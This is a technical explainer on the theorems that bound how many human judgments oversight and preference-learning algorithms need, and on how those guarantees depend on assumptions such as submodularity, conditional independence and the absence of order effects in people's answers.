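# Structural Assumptions in AI Oversight Algorithms: What Their Guarantees Depend On

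## What an efficiency guarantee for human oversight says

People oversee an AI system by comparing its answers, approving or blocking its actions, and correcting its mistakes. Developers also use these judgments as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a preference model to these comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it.

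An efficiency guarantee is a theorem that bounds how many human answers a method needs, or how far its result can fall short of the best possible one. Such theorems hold only under stated assumptions. Some concern the amount of data, while structural assumptions concern matters such as how one answer relates to the next, or whether the rule to be learned is among those the method considers.

### Scarce answers

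Such theorems are of interest because human judgments are expensive and people's attention is limited. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots that remember them, paid 87 participants $14 an hour for about half an hour each and collected 821 usable judgments, at roughly 75 cents per judgment. At that rate, 200,000 comparisons would cost about $150,000, and experts charge more than crowd workers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), on software built around AI agents, warns that people review less well when approval requests come too often or under time pressure, so asking for more reviews can make the reviews worse.

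Researchers let an algorithm decide which outputs to show, which questions to ask, or which cases to hand to a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates a single comparison with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The user prefers the second reply.

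That comparison is one query. The method assumes that the user's pick depends on a reward function, which gives each answer a number for how much the user values it. Nobody observes these numbers. A choice model connects them to the user's behaviour with a formula for the probability of each pick, given the reward function.

Suppose the method considers only two reward functions, one that favours careful answers and one that favours short ones, and starts with even odds between them (the prior). Suppose also that, under the choice model, a user who prefers careful answers picks the longer reply 80% of the time, and a user who prefers short answers picks it 20% of the time. If the user picks the longer reply, Bayes' rule moves the odds to 80–20 (the posterior). Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the remaining uncertainty, which drops from 1 bit to 0.72. The query's information gain is this drop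 averaged over the answers the user might give, here 0.28 bits. A second question of the same kind would add only about 0.18 bits.

A greedy algorithm calculates this gain for every available query, asks the query with the largest gain, updates the odds and repeats, without planning ahead. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) choose a robot's questions this way because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. Krause and Guestrin (2005) proved in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that, under an important condition, greedy selection obtains at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size.

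Two measures of efficiency are common. One is the number of human answers needed to reach a set accuracy with a set probability. The other is regret, the total loss over all rounds compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the best single response style would have pleased a user in 700 rounds out of 1,000, and the learning system pleased them in 640, its regret is 60. A useful regret bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Researchers are also trying to make the bound depend on the difficulty of the particular task, as in Zhang (2026), *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

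*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) uses "regret" in a looser sense. It divides a fixed budget of human labels among many tasks on which an AI also makes predictions. Its "allocation regret" is the gap in estimation error, at the end of the budget, between its method and an oracle that knew from the start how hard each task was. This measure does not add up losses along the way.

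### The parts of a theorem

An efficiency guarantee is a claim that, if certain premises hold, an algorithm will bring a particular quantity within a specified margin of a benchmark. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) prove a fairly clear example in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, for a method called Dope.

The algorithm starts with a pool of L prompts, each with a few candidate answers, and each answer has d measured features. Before anyone replies, it computes how often to ask about each prompt so that the replies will cover all directions in the feature space. It then asks n questions at those frequencies. In the simpler version, people score every answer they see, and the algorithm fits a reward function to the scores by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared prediction error relative to the true reward function is at most a constant times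 (d² + d log(1/δ))/n, even on the prompt where the error is largest.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions that the true reward is a weighted sum of the d features, with the same weights for every prompt, and that the noise in people's scores is independent from one score to the next.

The bound does not depend on L, the number of prompts in the pool. With d = 50 features, the algorithm never needs to ask about more than d(d+1)/2 = 1,275 prompts, whether the pool holds ten thousand or ten million. It can ignore the rest because, under the linear assumption, every reply gives information about the same 50 weights.

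One way to measure how much an assumption contributes to a guarantee is to compare the best bounds with and without it. Without linearity or a replacement assumption, a reply about one prompt is no evidence about any other. If the number of replies, n, is smaller than the number of prompts, L, at least one prompt gets no reply and its error has no bound. If n is larger, each prompt gets about n/L replies and the error shrinks like L/n. For ten million prompts and d = 50 features, that error is about 4,000 times larger than the d²/n bound with linearity, ignoring constants.

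Mukherjee and colleagues compare Dope with uniform sampling under the same linear assumption, which separates the algorithm's contribution from the assumption's. In their example, only one of the L lists carries information about a certain feature. Uniform sampling picks that list once in L draws on average, and their argument then gives an error rate of dL/n. Dope avoids this extra error by choosing lists more carefully, provided the linear assumption holds.

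A gap between two upper bounds may also just reflect a weak proof, and only a lower bound can show whether it does. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give such a bound for a method that keeps choosing answer pairs until it can predict the preferred answer in every pair. The main difficulty term in their count of labels matches the lower bound up to a factor that depends on how lopsided people's preferences can get. By their formula, this factor is about 1.2 if no two answers differ by more than 2 points of reward, and about 19 if they can differ by 5.

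| Work | Algorithm | Quantity bounded | Benchmark | Main premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and Guestrin | Greedy selection | Information gained | Best set of the same size | Observations independent, given the hidden quantity |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Frequencies fixed in advance | Worst squared prediction error | True reward function | Linear reward, independent noise |
| Zhao and Jun | Design revised in rounds | Labels needed to get every pair right | Lower bound for equally reliable methods | True parameter exists, known choice model, independent labels, no exact ties |
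| Ye and colleagues | More labels where another is likely to help most | Estimation error when the budget ends | Oracle that knows each task's difficulty | Independent draws from a fixed population for each task |

### Mathematical premises and premises about people

The premises in the last column need different kinds of support. Only data on people can support the assumption that their answers do not depend on the order of the questions. The 63% result requires submodularity (roughly, diminishing returns from extra questions), which is a property of a function, so a mathematician can prove it from the chosen model without data from annotators.

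The proof still needs an assumption, because Krause and Guestrin show that information gain is not submodular in general. In their counterexample, the hidden fact is whether two coin flips match. Neither flip alone gives any information about this, but both together determine it. Something similar can happen with a person. Suppose a person chooses between the same two answers twice, with left and right swapped the second time, and we want to know whether they choose by content or by screen position. Either pick alone fits both explanations, but the two together settle the question, because someone choosing by position picks the same side twice. A greedy algorithm would calculate no gain from either question on its own and might never select them.

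Conditional independence restores submodularity. It means that once the hidden quantity is fixed, one observation has no bearing on another. For Krause and Guestrin's temperature sensors, this is an assumption about instrument noise. For an annotator with a fixed reward function, it is a psychological assumption that choices are unaffected by fatigue, memory of earlier replies, or contrast with the pair just seen. Bıyık and colleagues mention submodularity in one sentence of their proof, as a known property of mutual information. The independence comes from their choice model, in which the probability of a pick depends only on the options offered and the person's reward function.

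### Three tests

Three tests follow for any guarantee of this kind.

1. Is the guaranteed quantity the one we care about?
2. Does the premise hold for real people?
3. How does the bound change when the premise is slightly false, and when it is badly false?

A theorem can be correct but guarantee nothing useful because it concerns the wrong quantity. Before information gain, a popular objective in robotics was "volume removal", which favours the query expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. This objective is submodular, so greedy selection comes with a guarantee. But Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query offering two identical options maximises it. An algorithm that only asked such queries would satisfy the guarantee and learn nothing about the reward function.

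Information gain avoids this trap because identical options score zero. However, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which tested question-choosing rules on a simulated human and robot, suggests that the rule can focus on disagreements in regions where the data barely constrain the model, instead of on the preferences that are still unresolved. Counting answers can also mislead. A person who ranks many items conveys more than one who picks a favourite but may need longer, so *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes maximising information per unit of cost.

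Sometimes researchers choose the objective so that the theorem will apply. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026), on picking test examples for improving prompts, openly does this. The theorem's premise is then true by construction, and the guarantee's value depends on whether the objective was worth maximising. Zhao and Jun leave a related gap. They guarantee a good reward model, but write that how much this improves the final language model is an open question.

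The oracle benchmark needs the same test, because coming close to an oracle matters little if the oracle barely beats splitting the labels evenly. The method of Ye and colleagues matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels on synthetic data, but at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey of 68 questions. It closed most of the gap to the oracle in both cases. The gains were largest where the best allocation was most uneven.

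Inconsistent answers from people do not necessarily violate the theorem's premises, because choice models already allow for random variation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. A choice model in which everyone picks their favourite 80% of the time predicts the same rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small and the exact match is luck, but random variation alone could produce this much inconsistency. Such variation increases the number of answers needed but does not invalidate the theorem.

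Systematic dependence between answers is more damaging, and there is good evidence that it occurs. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items, covering all 120 possible orders. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best one scored somewhat higher. An annotator working on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a run of very subjective texts led them to rate the next ones as less subjective. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reviews decades of survey research in which the wording and order of questions changed the answers, with a larger effect on opinions than on facts. Preferences between AI answers are mostly opinions, so conditional independence looks doubtful as a literal description of annotators, though it is harder to say how much harm comes from assuming it anyway.

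Experiments on efficiency often cannot test whether human choices fit the assumed model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 choices to match conventional training on 200,000. A reward model trained on real human feedback made these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between two rewards matters. Asghari and colleagues fairly point out that this simulator is far larger than the models learning from it, so its preferences are not artificially simple. But its answers still follow the assumed choice model exactly, with no fatigue or order effects.

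Some bounds weaken gradually when their assumptions are wrong. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) studies how to choose which types of input to give a classifier. When conditional independence holds only approximately, greedy selection still has a guarantee, but it weakens as the remaining dependence increases. *Regression Under Human Assistance* (2019) uses a greedy algorithm to divide cases between people and a machine. The algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least 1/(1 + 1/(1 − α)) of the optimum, where α measures the departure from submodularity. This share is a half at α = 0, a third at α = 0.5 and about 9% at α = 0.9.

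Other bounds can fail completely because of a single pair. Zhao and Jun require that no pair be an exact tie. In one of their examples, all but one of the d pairs are clear-cut and the last has a small reward difference ε. Their greedy method then needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is about 200, up to constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.01 it is about 10,000, nearly all of them for the one close pair, and at ε = 0 no number is enough. Close calls are common. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* rated 148 of the 821 pairs "about the same". A theorem that didn't require the learner to get near-ties right would avoid this problem, and for most purposes it would probably lose little, since a person who barely prefers one answer is barely worse off with the other.

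## Submodularity: diminishing returns from a set of questions

The 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies to a batch of questions that an overseer fixes in advance, provided the batch's value has two properties. Write this value as F(S), where S is the set of questions in the batch and an empty batch is worth 0. F is monotone if adding a question never lowers it. F is submodular if a question adds at least as much to a small batch A as to any larger batch B that includes all of A:

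F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B), for any question x outside B.

Suppose a company wants people to check whether a chatbot follows its content policy, and can pay them to read two test conversations. Conversation A tests 10 rules of the policy. B tests 10 other rules. C tests 5 of A's rules, 5 of B's and 1 more. Let F be the number of rules tested at least once. Adding A to an empty batch increases F by 10, but adding it to a batch that already has C increases F by only 5. A greedy algorithm picks C first because it tests the most rules, 11, then adds A or B and ends with 16. The best pair, A and B, tests 20, so the greedy choice achieves 80% of the optimum.

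### Why greedy selection gets at least 63%

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the general result in 1978. Let OPT be the value of the best batch of k questions, and let S be the set of questions the greedy algorithm has picked so far.

1. Adding the whole best batch to S would bring the value to at least OPT, because F is monotone.
2. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of those k questions to S separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together. They therefore sum to at least the remaining gap, OPT − F(S).
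3. At least one of the k questions must then close 1/k of the gap, and the greedy pick does at least as well.
4. Each pick leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k picks at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT is missing, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

For k = 2 the missing part is at most 25%, so the 80% in the example is close to the worst case. Krause and Guestrin also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for choosing informative observations can guarantee a better constant than 1 − 1/e.

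An overseer can also get a stronger guarantee by asking more questions. A greedy batch of 2k questions gets at least 86% of the value of the best k, and a batch of 3k gets at least 95%, by a lemma used in *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives* (Bogunovic, Zhao and Cevher, 2018).

### What conditional independence asks of people

For information gain, diminishing returns follow from conditional independence. Let U stand for the person's preferences and x for their answer to a new question. Sankaran, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions*, write the gain from adding x to a batch A as

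H(x | A) − H(x | A, U),

where H is entropy. The left term measures how unpredictable the new answer is to someone who has seen the other answers. The right term measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who also knew the person's preferences. Under conditional independence the other answers are no help to that second observer, so the right term is the same for every batch. The left term can only shrink as the batch grows, because extra information never makes an answer less predictable on average. The gain therefore shrinks too.

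In the earlier example, the user picks their preferred style of answer 80% of the time, so the right term is always 0.722 bits. Over three questions the left term falls from 1 bit to 0.904 and then 0.855, so the gains are 0.278, 0.182 and 0.133 bits.

The psychological assumption concerns the right-hand term, which stays constant only if earlier questions don't affect the new answer. Fatigue, memory of earlier replies, and learning can all violate this assumption. For example, an annotator may learn by working out their own standard during the first ten examples.

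Order effects cause a more basic problem, because F gives one number to a set and a set has no order. If answers depend on the order of the questions, F has no definite value until someone fixes or randomises the order. Randomising lets us define F as an average over orders, but it doesn't make the answers independent.

Including the disturbance in the hidden quantity U may make the answers conditionally independent again. For example, U could include both a person's preferences and their habit of choosing the left-hand option. But the algorithm will then use questions to learn about the habit, and information about the preferences alone can still fail to be submodular, as in the earlier example of the same pair shown twice with the sides swapped.

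### How large order effects are

Some order effects are very large. In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) repeated two other classic experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries.

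One of these asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Support was lower when a question about a serious defect in the baby came first, by about 21 percentage points in two German samples, 10 in the larger American one and 3 in Sweden. In Japan, however, support was higher by under 2 points, which chance could explain. Answers to the question about the defect hardly depended on the order.

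The other experiment asked whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to spend money on elections. Americans' support for business spending rose by 5 points when the question about unions came first, apparently because people wanted to treat both sides alike. There was no effect in the four samples where respondents already viewed the two groups about equally.

Stark and colleagues chose questions that researchers already knew to interact, so we can't infer from these numbers what happens with a typical pair. Education made no consistent difference, so hiring better-educated annotators may not avoid the problem. The differences between countries, however, were almost the same in both orders. The correlation between countries' results in the two orders was at least 0.91 for every question. A learner that only has to identify which of two groups is more favourable can tolerate a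 shift that would mislead one that has to estimate the level of support.

Order effects may also be regular enough to model. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, used 70 national surveys to test the prediction that the share of people who answer two questions the same way, both yes or both no, doesn't depend on the order of the questions, even where support for each item does. The data fitted the prediction well. But Inside Science reported that the pattern failed in a survey with a third question between the two, and most pairs in a long batch have other questions between them.

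### Two questions that only work together

Diminishing returns can fail even when every answer is honest and stable, because of what the overseer wants to know. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a reviewer holds two political parties to the same standard. One question asks whether a chatbot may tell a certain joke about party X, and another asks the same about party Y. The reviewer has a settled yes or no for each, and the overseer considers all four combinations equally likely. The overseer is trying to learn whether the two answers differ.

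As with the two coin flips earlier, either answer alone gives 0 bits about the target, and the two together give 1 bit. We can add two vaguer questions about fairness to the pool, each worth 0.1 bit on its own.

With a budget of two questions, the greedy algorithm first picks a vague one, because it provides 0.1 bits and a joke question by itself provides none. A joke question would still add nothing by itself, so the algorithm then picks the other vague one and ends with at most 0.2 bits out of a possible 1. If the vague questions were worth 0.001 bits each, it would end with at most 0.002, so in general the algorithm can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best possible result.

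Conditional independence fails here because someone who knows that the two answers differ can infer either answer from the other. The problem disappears if the target is the pair of opinions. Each joke question then provides a full bit whatever else is in the batch, and the greedy algorithm picks both. So aiming questions at a person's underlying opinions and working out the comparison afterwards is often safer. An algorithm could also score every pair of questions, but a pool of 1,000 questions has 499,500 pairs.

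### Choosing comparisons

Dope, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, avoids the 37% loss altogether by choosing how often to ask about each prompt instead of choosing a set of prompts. If A_i is the matrix of features for the answers to prompt i, and π_i is the share of questions about that prompt, the method maximises

log det(Σ π_i A_i A_iᵀ).

The determinant is large when the questions cover all directions in the feature space. This problem is convex, so standard software can find the best frequencies. Mukherjee and colleagues extend a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to prove that the same frequencies also minimise the largest prediction uncertainty across prompts.

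The method still needs independent answers. In the earlier example with 50 features, it needs at most 1,275 prompts, so a budget of 20,000 questions means asking each one roughly 16 times or more. A person who sees the same prompt 16 times will remember their first score. Asking 16 different people solves this, but they must all share the same reward weights.

In tests on two public datasets, Dope matched the ranking accuracy of its closest competitors with 150 questions instead of 500 on one dataset and 300 instead of 1,000 on the other. The answers came from a choice model fitted to the data, so they were independent by construction.

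### Choosing which cases go to people

*Regression Under Human Assistance* applies greedy selection to triage. Its algorithm first gives every training case to a model. It then gives people the case whose transfer most reduces the total loss, refits the model to the remaining cases, and repeats these steps until people have their quota.

The algorithm's guarantee is half of the optimum when α, the departure from submodularity, is zero, and the fraction falls as α rises. As printed, the theorem applies this fraction to the negative logarithm of the loss. The theorem's conditions keep that quantity below zero, so half of the optimum would be better than the optimum. The bound makes sense if it refers to the improvement over full automation. If the best split between humans and the machine cuts the loss from 100 to 25, half of that improvement on a log scale means a loss of 50.

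The premise about people is demanding. On every case, the squared human error must be smaller than a fixed fraction of the squared true value. Suppose people rate how harmful comments are, and the fraction is a quarter. Their ratings must then be off by less than 4 points when the true score is 8, and by less than half a point when it is 1. When the true score is 0, even a perfect rating fails because the inequality is strict. Harmless comments are presumably common in moderation, so whether the premise holds can depend on where the scale starts.

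The human error is also a fixed number for each case, so people in this model do as well on the hundredth case of a shift as on the first, and a longer queue doesn't reduce their accuracy.

The premise doesn't require people to be better than the model. The paper proves that human error on a case can exceed the error of a model fitted to that case alone. Handing the case to a person still lowers the training loss, because the loss includes a penalty on the size of the model's weights. The greedy algorithm therefore always fills the human quota, even when a smaller quota would give better predictions.

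### Recommendations that double as questions

A system that shows someone several options can use their pick both to serve them and to learn about them. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, prove that these aims don't conflict if people always pick their favourite. The best set of k options to recommend is then also the best question with k options, judged by how good the system's next recommendation will be.

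To see why, suppose that instead of asking any given question, the system offers the options it would have recommended after each possible pick. People then choose for themselves, so they do at least as well as when the system chooses for them. Some recommendation set is therefore worth at least as much as the best question. In the other direction, a system can recommend whichever option the person picks from a set, so using the set as a question is worth at least as much as using it as a recommendation.

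Suppose half of users want detailed answers and half want brief ones. A detailed answer is worth 10 to people who want detail and 0 to the others, a brief answer is the reverse, and a medium answer is worth 7 to everyone. A greedy algorithm picks the medium answer first because it is the best single option, then adds one of the others, for an average of 8.5. Offering the detailed and brief answers together averages 10.

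When people pick without error, this value is monotone and submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), on helping people overturn unfavourable automated decisions, uses this guarantee for its choice sets. But suppose people pick each wrong option 10% of the time. A set with one option worth 10 and one worthless option then has an average value of 9, and adding a second worthless option lowers it to 8. The value is still submodular under this error model but no longer monotone, and the proof of the guarantee needs both properties.

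Under the logistic model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, the value of a question isn't even submodular in its options. Viappiani and Boutilier instead choose options as if people made no mistakes, and bound how much logistic mistakes can reduce the value. Information gain from a batch of separate Bradley–Terry comparisons is still submodular, because the answers are conditionally independent under that model.

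### When returns diminish only approximately

The proof of the 63% result uses submodularity only in step 2, to show that the separate gains sum to at least the joint gain. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) uses a weaker condition, that the separate gains sum to at least γ times the joint gain, whatever the batch already contains. The largest such γ is the submodularity ratio. It is 1 for a monotone submodular function and 0 for the two joke questions, whose separate gains are 0 and whose joint gain is 1.

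Their bound also uses the curvature, c, which measures how far a question's gain can fall as the batch grows. At c = 0 the gain never falls, and at c = 1 it can fall to zero. Greedy selection achieves at least a fraction (1/c)(1 − e^(−cγ)) of the optimum. Bian and colleagues prove that this bound is tight, meaning that for any γ and c there is a function on which greedy selection achieves exactly this fraction.

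| Submodularity ratio γ | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This also improves the guarantee for triage. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that γ is at least 1 − α, for the same α as in *Regression Under Human Assistance*. With c = 1, the bound then gives 63% instead of 50% at α = 0, and 39% instead of 33% at α = 0.5.

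γ can be below 1 even when people answer independently. If a designer minimises the average uncertainty about the reward weights, instead of maximising the log determinant, the objective is not submodular in general. Bian and colleagues derive bounds on γ and c for this objective. In their experiments, greedy selection found designs about as good as those of the standard convex method, usually about 100 times faster. Results like this are a better reason to use greedy selection than the worst-case percentage.

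*Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2016) gives a much more pessimistic result. It considers a submodular function whose values can each be off by up to a fraction ε. Let n be the number of questions in the pool. If ε shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2) as the pool grows, then for some of these functions, the share of the optimum that any algorithm can reach tends to zero unless it makes exponentially many evaluations. For 10,000 questions, n^(−1/2) is 1%.

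The hard case is a pool with a hidden set of valuable questions. Almost any large batch contains about the average share of them, so its value is close to what one would predict from its size alone. Small errors can make the actual and predicted values exactly equal. Evaluating batches then gives no information about which questions are valuable.

The theorem matters mainly for very large pools. With errors of 10%, its formula caps the achievable share of the optimum at about 63% for 10,000 questions and 20% for a million. Small batches are also safer, because greedy selection tolerates errors well below 1/k. For a batch of 20, Horel and Singer's bound guarantees 46% of the optimum with errors of 1%, and 18% with errors of 5%. If the curvature c is below 1, picking the questions with the highest individual values also guarantees a constant share, which is 33% when c = 0.5 and errors are 10%.

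The two results are compatible because γ depends on the gains from adding questions, whereas ε bounds the error in a batch's total value. If a batch is worth 100 and the next question adds 1, a 1% error in the total is as large as the gain. Such errors can make questions look worthless separately and valuable together, which is what a low γ means. Horel and Singer's hard functions must either be non-monotone or have a γ that tends to zero as the pool grows, because otherwise the bound of Bian and colleagues would contradict Horel and Singer's theorem.

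Order effects can produce errors far above 1%. In one of the German samples, 80% of people supported legal abortion for the married woman when that question came first and 60% when it came second, so the entropy of the answer rose from 0.72 bits to 0.97. Someone who planned a batch using the first figure would underestimate the left term of the information gain by about a quarter. The error in the gain itself could be larger or smaller, since the order may also change how noisy each person's answer is.

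Nobody seems to have measured γ or ε on human answers. Bian and colleagues derive γ from the mathematics of each objective, and *Regression Under Human Assistance* gives a formula for α that assumes the human errors are known. Measuring γ exactly would mean testing every possible batch, but a small experiment could detect large violations. Researchers could take 10 questions, randomly assign each person to answer one or two of them, and see how well each batch predicts the answer to another question in a later session. With 200 people for each of the 55 possible batches, the experiment would need 11,000 people, less than half the number Stark and colleagues surveyed.

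## Adaptive submodularity: questions chosen in the light of earlier answers

An overseer who sees each answer before choosing the next question may need far fewer questions than one who chooses them all in advance. Suppose 1,023 chatbot replies run from mild to offensive, and a reviewer accepts every reply up to some point and rejects everything beyond it. There are 1,024 possible cut-off points. Asking about the middle reply in the remaining range eliminates half of the possibilities each time, so ten questions find the cut-off. An overseer who chooses the questions in advance must ask about all 1,023 replies, because skipping one would leave it unclear whether the cut-off falls just before or just after that reply.

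The 63% theorem for batches doesn't cover this procedure, because each question depends on earlier answers. The overseer chooses a policy, which is a rule for picking the next question given any record of earlier questions and answers. Golovin and Krause (2010) extended the idea of diminishing returns to policies in *Adaptive Submodularity*.

### Diminishing returns after every possible answer

Let φ be the full list of answers that a person would give to the questions in the pool. Nobody knows φ in advance, but the overseer has a prior over the possibilities. Let ψ be the record so far, and S the set of questions in it. The expected gain from a further question x is

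Δ(x | ψ) = E[f(S ∪ {x}, φ) − f(S, φ) | ψ],

where f is the value of a set of questions given the person's answers, and the average runs over every φ that fits the record.

The value f is adaptive monotone if this gain is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if the gain from a question never rises as the record grows, so that Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all of ψ. The inequality must hold for every record that could occur, including records with unlikely answers, and not just on average.

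The property also depends on the prior. Suppose an auditor checks a model's replies for a certain fault, and f counts the faulty replies found. If faults occur independently, finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another, and f is adaptive submodular. But suppose the model has the fault either in every reply or in none, with equal probability. The first check finds 0.5 faults on average, but if it finds one, the next check is certain to find another. The expected gain has doubled, so f is not adaptive submodular, even though it is just a count. Golovin and Krause use an example with this structure to show that submodularity for each fixed φ doesn't imply adaptive submodularity. A fault that comes from training will often affect many replies, so an auditor should expect something closer to the second case.

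### What greedy selection achieves

If f has both properties, a greedy algorithm that asks k questions gets at least 63% of the expected value of the best k-question policy. The proof is like the one for batches, except that it uses a bound on policies. After any record, k more questions from the best policy can add at most the sum of the k largest current gains.

During questioning, an overseer can also use that sum as an upper limit on what any policy could still add with k more questions. A gain calculated earlier remains an upper limit on that question's gain later, so a program can skip most recalculations. This made the algorithm roughly 4 to 40 times faster in two sensor-placement problems.

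The guarantee weakens gradually as the algorithm's picks get worse. If each pick has at least half the gain of the best available question, the algorithm gets at least 39%. Golovin and Krause use this to show that the prior can be somewhat wrong. If the assumed probability of every φ is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, greedy selection gets at least 49%.

This tolerance allows only small errors on each question, because φ is a whole pattern of answers and the errors multiply across questions. Suppose a choice model assigns probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5% to the two answers to each question when the truth is 50–50. Over a pool of 60 questions, the assumed probability of a pattern can be almost 19 times too high or 22 times too low, and the guarantee falls to about 0.25%. Actual performance could be much better, since the gains the algorithm compares may be more accurate than the probabilities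 of entire patterns.

### The corrected bound on the number of questions

An overseer often wants to reach a fixed target with as few questions as possible. Let Q be the required value, and let η be the smallest amount by which an unfinished record can fall short of it. An earlier version of Golovin and Krause's theorem bounded the average number of questions by ln(Q/η) + 1 times the average under the best policy, provided the overseer can tell from the record when the target has been reached. In 2017 Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof. The corrected theorem squares the factor and requires stronger forms of both properties. Golovin and Krause left open whether the original bound was true.

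The correction matters a good deal in practice. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely reward functions, people answer without error, and the aim is to eliminate all but one. Then Q = 1 and η = 1/1,000. If the best policy needs ten questions on average, the original bound on the greedy algorithm's average was 79 questions, and the corrected bound is 625. Any procedure that eliminates at least one candidate with each question finishes within 999 questions, so 625 is a weak guarantee.

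A separate theorem about the worst case didn't need correcting. It involves δ, the probability of the least likely φ, which is also 1/1,000 in this example. The worst-case theorem gives the stronger result here, even for the average.

| Goal | Greedy guarantee | With 1,000 equally likely candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Most value from k questions | At least 1 − 1/e of the best | 63% |
| Fewest questions on average | At most (ln(Q/η) + 1)² times the best | 62.5 times |
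| Fewest questions in the worst case | At most ln(Q/(δη)) + 1 times the best | 14.8 times |
| Smallest total shortfall, summed over rounds | At most 4 times the best | 4 times |

Both Dasgupta and Kosaraju et al. had already used other arguments to prove logarithmic bounds for eliminating hypotheses, so that application does not depend on the flawed proof.

Golovin and Krause prove, under standard complexity assumptions, that without adaptive submodularity no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best policy for a pool of n questions, for any ε > 0. In their hard cases, one question is valuable, and the answers to certain groups of questions together encode which one it is, but no single answer reveals anything about it. A policy that starts with the right group finds the valuable question quickly, while a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing that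 group.

### Ruling out reward functions

Elimination qualifies when people answer without error, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let f be the total prior probability of the candidates eliminated so far. For a given yes-or-no question, let a be the prior probability of the remaining candidates that predict "yes", and b that of the remaining candidates that predict "no". A "yes" has probability a/(a + b) and eliminates b. A "no" has probability b/(a + b) and eliminates a. The expected gain is therefore

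2ab/(a + b).

This gain increases with a and with b. Further answers can only remove candidates, so a and b cannot increase, and neither can the gain, whatever the person says. The greedy algorithm picks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Researchers call this generalised binary search, and the search for the reviewer's cut-off is its simplest case.

This method eliminates candidates permanently, so a single wrong answer can rule out the correct one. If the reviewer answers 5% of questions incorrectly, a ten-question search for the cut-off ends in the wrong place about 40% of the time.

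### Persistent errors and the EC² objective

Asking a question again doesn't help if the reviewer has misremembered a rule, because they will give the same wrong answer each time. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) handles such persistent errors by making several copies of each candidate, one for each pattern of errors the person might make. If exactly one answer out of 100 is wrong, for example, each candidate has 100 copies. Each copy predicts every answer with certainty, so eliminating copies is still adaptive submodular. But it is the wrong objective, because the overseer wants to know which candidate is right, not which copy of it.

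An example adapted from theirs shows how many tests this can waste. Suppose a reviewer has a blind spot on exactly one of 100 topics, all equally likely, and the overseer only needs to know whether that topic is medical advice. A test on a topic reveals whether the blind spot is there. The best policy is to test medical advice and stop. Generalised binary search gives all 100 tests the same score, since each would eliminate the same expected share of the possibilities. It may therefore test the other topics first and need about 50 tests on average.

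EC², the method Golovin and colleagues propose, instead counts pairs of possibilities whose difference matters to the overseer. It weights each pair by the product of its two prior probabilities. A test removes a pair if it rules out at least one member. In the example there are 99 such pairs, each pairing medical advice with one other topic. The medical test removes all 99 whatever the result. A test on any other topic removes all 99 with probability 1/100 and one pair otherwise, so it removes 1.98 pairs on average. EC² therefore starts with the medical test.

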